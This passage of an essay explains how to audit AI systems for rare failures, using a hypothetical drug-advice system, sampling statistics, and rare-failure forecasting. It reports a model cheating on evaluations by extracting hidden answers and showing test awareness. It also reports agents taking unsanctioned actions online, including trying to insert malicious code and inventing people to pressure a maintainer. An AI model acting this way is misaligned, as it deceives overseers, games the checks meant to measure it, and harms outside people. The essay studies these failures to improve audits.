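His formal version compares the system with an aligned one, meaning roughly one that acts as its developers would want. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the delay in decisions before the system can learn from one, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with the aligned system, to be at most some constant times

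ρ*k*√*T*.

The square root means the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working. Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision loses at most 1 unit, and the delay is 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the limit on the total loss is 100 × 1,000, or 100,000 units, which is 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit falls to 0.01 per decision. But if one bad decision could lose a million units, the limit would be far too high to be reassuring.

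The mathematics guarantees such a limit only for convex training problems, in which every local minimum of the error is also the global minimum. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar limit there. The argument also requires that developers can score the system's decisions correctly. If the pharmacists who rate System B's answers all wrongly believe that the troublesome drug is safe, monthly retraining will not correct the mistake.

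A system that recommends films comes close to meeting the condition, since a bad suggestion wastes an evening and viewers soon complain. A system that gives advice about drugs usually doesn't meet it. If System B answers 10,000 questions a month and its developers retrain it monthly, it will give about 200 wrong answers about the troublesome drug before the first correction. The hospital can reasonably judge System B by its average if each wrong answer leads only to a phone call. But if one of them can kill a patient, the retraining comes too late for that patient, which is why some safety standards cover every input instead of the average.

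Whether the stakes are low also depends on who is affected. Any one answer in 10,000 may matter little to a hospital group but a great deal to the patient who receives it. Judging a system by its average results is easiest to defend when each wrong answer does little harm to the person who gets it and the same people also get the right answers.

Christiano warns that a situation can be dangerous even if every individual decision is low-stakes, because harm can build up in pieces too small for anyone to notice or understand. Suppose an adviser always recommends a safe drug but slightly favours one manufacturer whenever several drugs would do. None of its answers harms a patient, and its accuracy is perfect. After some years, the hospital may depend on that manufacturer for most of its medicines, even though nobody decided that it should.

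## How an audit should test and report the gap

To weigh a system's wrong answers against its right ones, a hospital needs to know how many wrong answers there are and which patients get them. It usually relies on an audit, in which someone asks the system a limited number of questions and infers from the answers how it would respond to all the others.

### What a random sample can miss

Suppose an auditor asks a system *n* questions, chosen at random from those its users ask, and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make this probability less than 5%. For large samples the cut-off is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 100 right answers in a row support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 1,000 lower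 that limit to about 0.3%.

An audit that samples 100 questions has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none about the drug System B gets wrong, and so of missing the fault. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 149 questions.

Now suppose the drug comes up in only 1 question in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 questions would miss it about 74% of the time, and the auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong answer. An auditor who found no failures in the smaller sample could correctly report that the failure rate was probably below 0.1%, but not that the system didn't fail. If people asked the system a million questions a day, it would give about 100 wrong answers daily.

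*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

The auditor also can't use the 3/*n* rule to determine whether the remaining risk is spread over every patient, as with System A, or falls on a few, as with System B.

### Searching for failures

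The auditor can test every drug on the list instead of waiting for a rare one to turn up. If System B covers 2,000 drugs, asking ten questions about each takes 20,000 questions. This would reveal any drug that the system always gets wrong, even one that comes up in only 1 in a million real questions. A random sample of 20,000 real questions would miss a drug that rare about 98% of the time.

The search can find a failure only if the list includes a question that triggers it. There are about 2 million pairs of 2,000 drugs, so if the system failed on only one pair, 20,000 questions would have about a 1% chance of including it. The search could also miss a failure that occurs only when a user misspells a drug's name or mentions that the patient is pregnant.

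This kind of search doesn't estimate how often the system fails in use. System B would get 10 of the 20,000 questions (0.05%) wrong, because the search tests every drug equally. The auditor still needs the 2% figure from the random sample to work out how many patients get wrong answers.

Auditors can also use software that keeps rewriting a question until the system fails. Jones and colleagues note that this kind of search can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss important ones if it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. For example, it might find a garbled 400-word question that makes System B fail but miss the plain question about the troublesome drug that a nurse asks every week.

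Asking the same question repeatedly, as Hägele and colleagues did, also lets the auditor estimate how likely it is to produce a failure. Jones and colleagues call this the *elicitation probability*. They found that a model that nearly always refused a request for dangerous instructions could still have a small chance of complying.

Small chances of failure add up over many questions. If users ask 1,000 questions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong answer, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 63%. In Jones and colleagues' tests, the chance that at least one request would succeed could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed.

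### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure how much worse the worst questions become as the sample grows, and assume the trend continues.

Suppose the worst of 100 questions typically fails 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 fails 1 time in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent halves, from −4 to −2, when the sample grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 questions will fail 1 time in 10, and the worst of 100,000 will fail about 1 time in 3 (10^(−½) ≈ 0.32). In that case, a 1,000-question test in which no question failed more than 1% of the time would still be a warning about wider use.

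To fit the trend, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*).

Among the most failure-prone questions, they expect the logarithm of the share with a score above ψ to fall roughly along a straight line,

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *S*(ψ) is that share, and *a* and *b* are constants. They estimate the line from the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger samples. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, those values tend towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

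The main experiment used a language model to write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Underestimates matter most because they give false reassurance, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

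A factor of ten is a wide margin for a hospital, and the models are now old. The method also suits gradual risks better than sudden ones. If System B always fails on one drug and never on anything else, a sample without that drug contains no failures and so no trend to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme cases. They also didn't study what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the test.

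### Two audits of recent models

An auditor must decide what counts as a failure before counting failures. In June 2026, the choice of definition changed the result of an audit by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was measuring the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

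GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
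|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If auditors count cheating as success, they accept an output however the model produced it. Counting it as failure is closer to requiring local commitment, because the model then has to do the task to pass. But a model that fails by cheating might still have been able to do the task honestly.

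Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which partly explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the general trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared. METR published all three figures, which let readers see how much the estimate depended on the scoring rule.

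In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case in which the overall rate was misleading. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models worked as agents on a cybersecurity challenge, for 122 runs in total. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it.

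The 8% figure doesn't describe any of the models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI recorded no such action by the remaining five models, but they had only 44 runs combined. A model with nine clean runs could still have a failure rate as high as 28%, so these results are weak evidence that the five are safer than Mythos 5.

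The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The 3/*n* rule assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but here one agent's behaviour may have affected the next.

AISI concludes that the agent took these actions to solve the challenge it had been set, so they should not be treated as lapses in pursuit. Errors in some prompts led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, although it sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told it to avoid deceiving people or to limit its use of the internet. The agent departed from its objective if that objective included solving the challenge without involving outsiders; otherwise, it pursued the objective too persistently. An auditor should therefore write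 down both the objective and its limits before the test.

### When a system recognises a test

The calculations so far assume that a system treats test questions like any other questions. That assumption is doubtful for some current models. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

Suppose System B recognises nine in ten test questions as tests, and answers those correctly even when they involve the troublesome drug. In a test with 20 questions about that drug, it would get about two wrong, and it would score 99.8% in the test but 98% in the hospital. If it recognised every test question, even a million correct answers would show only that it rarely fails in tests.

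A system could also behave worse in a test than outside it. An agent that believes it is in a fictional scenario might attack a target it would leave alone if it thought the target was real. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the results don't show how often the public versions of these models would behave this way.

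METR is somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see. It reasons that if OpenAI's practices reveal such faults, they would probably also reveal more serious ones. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. That is a reasonable warning against reading too much into a clean record. The reassurance is weaker, because detecting obvious cheating doesn't show that OpenAI would also detect carefully hidden cheating.

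METR adds that a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model is evading detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A hospital can at least compare test results with ordinary use. Its pharmacists could check 1,000 answers that System B gave to real patients the previous month. If they found 20 wrong, the failure rate would be 2%, compared with 0.2% in the test, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a large difference.

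An auditor should also disclose the terms under which it worked. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says these terms didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Which standard to apply

Accurate results alone don't show whether a system is good enough. If the standard is average accuracy, Systems A and B both pass at any threshold of 98% or lower.

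*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with this standard using an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The app might be 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate without finding a single case.

They discuss two measures that help with this. *Recall* is the share of real dangers that a system catches, and *precision* is the share of its warnings that are correct. Suppose 10 in every 100 drug questions concern a dangerous combination, including the two that involve System B's troublesome drug, and that System B calls those two safe. Then the results are as follows:

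| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| System B | 98% | 80% | 100% |

System A catches more of the dangers but gives more false alarms, so which system is better depends on whether the hospital cares more about catching dangers or avoiding false alarms. The F1 score, a common measure that takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, hides most of this difference because it is 0.91 for System A and 0.89 for System B. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that choosing a measure is partly a judgement about which harms matter, and that developers should document it as such.

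A stricter standard requires a minimum accuracy on each kind of question. System B fails this standard if the auditor treats questions involving the troublesome drug as a separate kind, because its accuracy on them is 0%. But if the patients who take the drug are spread evenly across age groups and sexes, System B will be 98% accurate for each of those groups. Reporting results by group helps only if the groups match the pattern of failure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test may represent each sex and each ethnic group properly but still include too few people from a particular combination of the two to show how the system performs for them.

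Carlsmith's standard of full alignment is stricter still. It covers every physically possible input that arrives through the channels the designers intended, so it doesn't cover someone directly changing the system's weights. Similarly, we wouldn't call a soldier disloyal just because brain surgery could make him change sides. No sample could show that a system meets this standard, because there are far too many possible inputs.

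*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* also describes a less demanding standard, under which a system is "practically aligned" if it doesn't behave in misaligned ways on any input it will actually receive. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system is supposed to send electricity to towns A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. If those storms never occurred there, the system would be practically aligned but not fully aligned.

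Carlsmith says practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. But full alignment has the advantage of not depending on anyone predicting or controlling the inputs. A new storm pattern could cut off town B without any change in the system. Carlsmith therefore treats it as a warning sign if an advanced system would harm people or seize power in some possible circumstances, even if its builders expect to avoid those circumstances.

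A hospital can use the same distinction. If it sends every question about the troublesome drug to a pharmacist, System B will never receive one, although it would still answer wrongly if it did. The auditor can check this filter much more easily than the system behind it, but still has to test it because it might miss a brand name or a misspelling.

Whether System B's errors count as misaligned depends on whether they come from its objectives, and Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way of deciding this. He suggests that if necessary we could stop talking about alignment and look only at unintended behaviour. An auditor could do the same, and require that the system give no dangerously wrong answer on the inputs it will actually receive. Requiring this for every possible input would be too much, since any system can act on false information. But a system doesn't have to answer every input,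 and Carlsmith allows that even a fully aligned one might shut down safely or ask a person for guidance when it receives an input its designers didn't intend.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets a general accuracy requirement for high-risk systems, along with some requirements about particular risks and groups. High-risk systems include certain products that need an independent safety assessment under existing EU law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a melanoma detector would probably qualify as a medical device of this kind, and that a drug adviser might too.

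Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life, but it sets no minimum figure (*Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of Articles 8 to 15 as amended in July 2026). The provider must state in the instructions the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines or court decisions that clarify what level is appropriate. They expect the technical standard now being prepared to deal mainly with procedure.

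The instructions must also mention known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. "When appropriate", they must give the system's performance for specific persons or groups. Patients who take a particular drug may or may not count as such a group, but once System B's provider knows that the system always fails on the drug, the drug is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. Instructions that gave only the 98% figure would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to mention such circumstances.

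Article 9, on managing risk, is more useful for a case like System B. It requires providers to make sure that the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable, as well as the remaining risk overall. A low overall risk therefore isn't enough if the risk from one drug is unacceptable. Providers must also test against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, which makes it harder to wait for the results and then choose the measure that makes the system look best.

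None of these duties applied as of October 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as their starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in education and law enforcement. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which would probably include a drug adviser that counted as a medical device.

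### What the three positions imply for an auditor

An auditor who judges a system's objective by its behaviour as a whole would conclude that Systems A and B both aim to give correct advice. If the drug came up in only 1 question in 10,000, this conclusion would be even stronger for System B, even if all its errors served a sponsor.

If a system has to pursue its objective in each case to pass, the auditor can't judge it by its overall score. System A passes on every question because its answers are always sensitive to the facts. For System B, the auditor would have to test whether its answers about the troublesome drug are also sensitive to the facts. A verdict on one kind of question might not hold for another, so the report would have to list the kinds tested.

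An auditor who thinks a standing function covers every case would look at what the makers intended and what the training selected for. If these gave both systems the function of providing correct advice, the auditor would record every wrong answer as a failure to perform that function. If the standing objective is instead a policy, an auditor would judge each system by whether it corrects its mistakes when shown good evidence.

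These auditors could agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether System B pursues its stated objective. If a report said only "the system pursues its objective," the hospital would learn more about what the auditor counts as pursuing an objective than about the system. The separate findings behind the verdict are more useful to the hospital.

### A worked report on System B

Suppose a hospital asks System B 10,000 questions a month and commissions an audit of it. System B's stated objective is to tell users whether a combination of drugs is safe. One drug is dangerous in every combination the hospital's patients take, and System B always calls those combinations safe. The auditor has no financial link to the developer and can publish without its approval. The auditor draws the main sample from the hospital's records and removes anything that would identify the questions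 as a test.

The findings might look like this, with invented figures throughout:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How often does it fail overall? | It got 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions wrong, or 2%. The true rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. |
| Where do the failures cluster? | All 20 involved one drug. The auditor then asked ten questions about each of 2,000 drugs, and System B got only the ten about this drug wrong. |
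| Do they repeat? | Yes. The auditor asked each of the 20 questions 30 times, and all 600 answers were wrong. |
| Did it have the capability? | Apparently. It described the drug's effects correctly in 48 of 50 separate questions. When the auditor listed the same effects without naming the drug, it recognised the danger in 47 of 50 cases. |
| Does it correct them when shown? | Within a conversation, yes. After reading a correct reference entry about one combination, it also corrected 38 of 40 related answers. It kept 49 of 50 correct answers when the auditor objected without evidence. In new conversations it went back to the original mistake. |
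| Which objectives remain compatible with the record? | It may aim to give correct advice but fail to use what it knows about this drug. It may instead aim to repeat whatever its reference source says, if the source wrongly lists the drug as safe. |
| How much harm does each failure do? | Every failure misses a danger. Last month there were about 200. Pharmacists caught 190, ten patients took the drugs together, and two of them needed hospital treatment. |

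Ten right answers about each of the other drugs make it unlikely that System B always fails on any of them. But if it failed on a quarter of the combinations involving one of them, all ten answers would still be right about 6% of the time. The auditor should report this limit instead of saying that the other 1,999 drugs are free of faults.

The capability finding comes from questions that set out one step at a time. System B therefore probably has the relevant knowledge, but it could still have trouble combining the steps.

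The two objectives in the table predict the same answers in every test the auditor ran. To distinguish them, the auditor could show System B an official-looking entry that contradicted strong evidence in the same conversation. If System B followed the evidence, that would suggest its objective is to give correct advice. The auditor also considered whether System B was promoting the drug's manufacturer. System B made no mistakes in 200 questions about the company's other 20 drugs, which is evidence against a general policy of favouring the company but not against an objective of promoting this one drug. As in the auditing exercises with hidden objectives, the auditor might learn more from the training data than from further questions.

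The harm finding separates the harm that occurred from the harm that could have occurred, so that the system doesn't get credit for harm that people prevented. Only two patients needed treatment, because pharmacists caught 95% of the mistakes. If they had caught none, and the same share of the patients who took the drugs together had been harmed, about 40 would have needed treatment. Similarly, in AISI's case, the most serious attempt failed because a person refused to approve the malicious code.

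Based on these findings, the auditor could recommend that the hospital send every question about the drug to a pharmacist and keep using System B for the rest. System B correctly answered all 980 questions about other drugs in the random sample, so its failure rate on such questions is probably below about 0.3%. It could still give up to 30 wrong answers a month, and nobody yet knows which drugs they would involve, so the hospital's pharmacists should keep checking a random sample of its answers.
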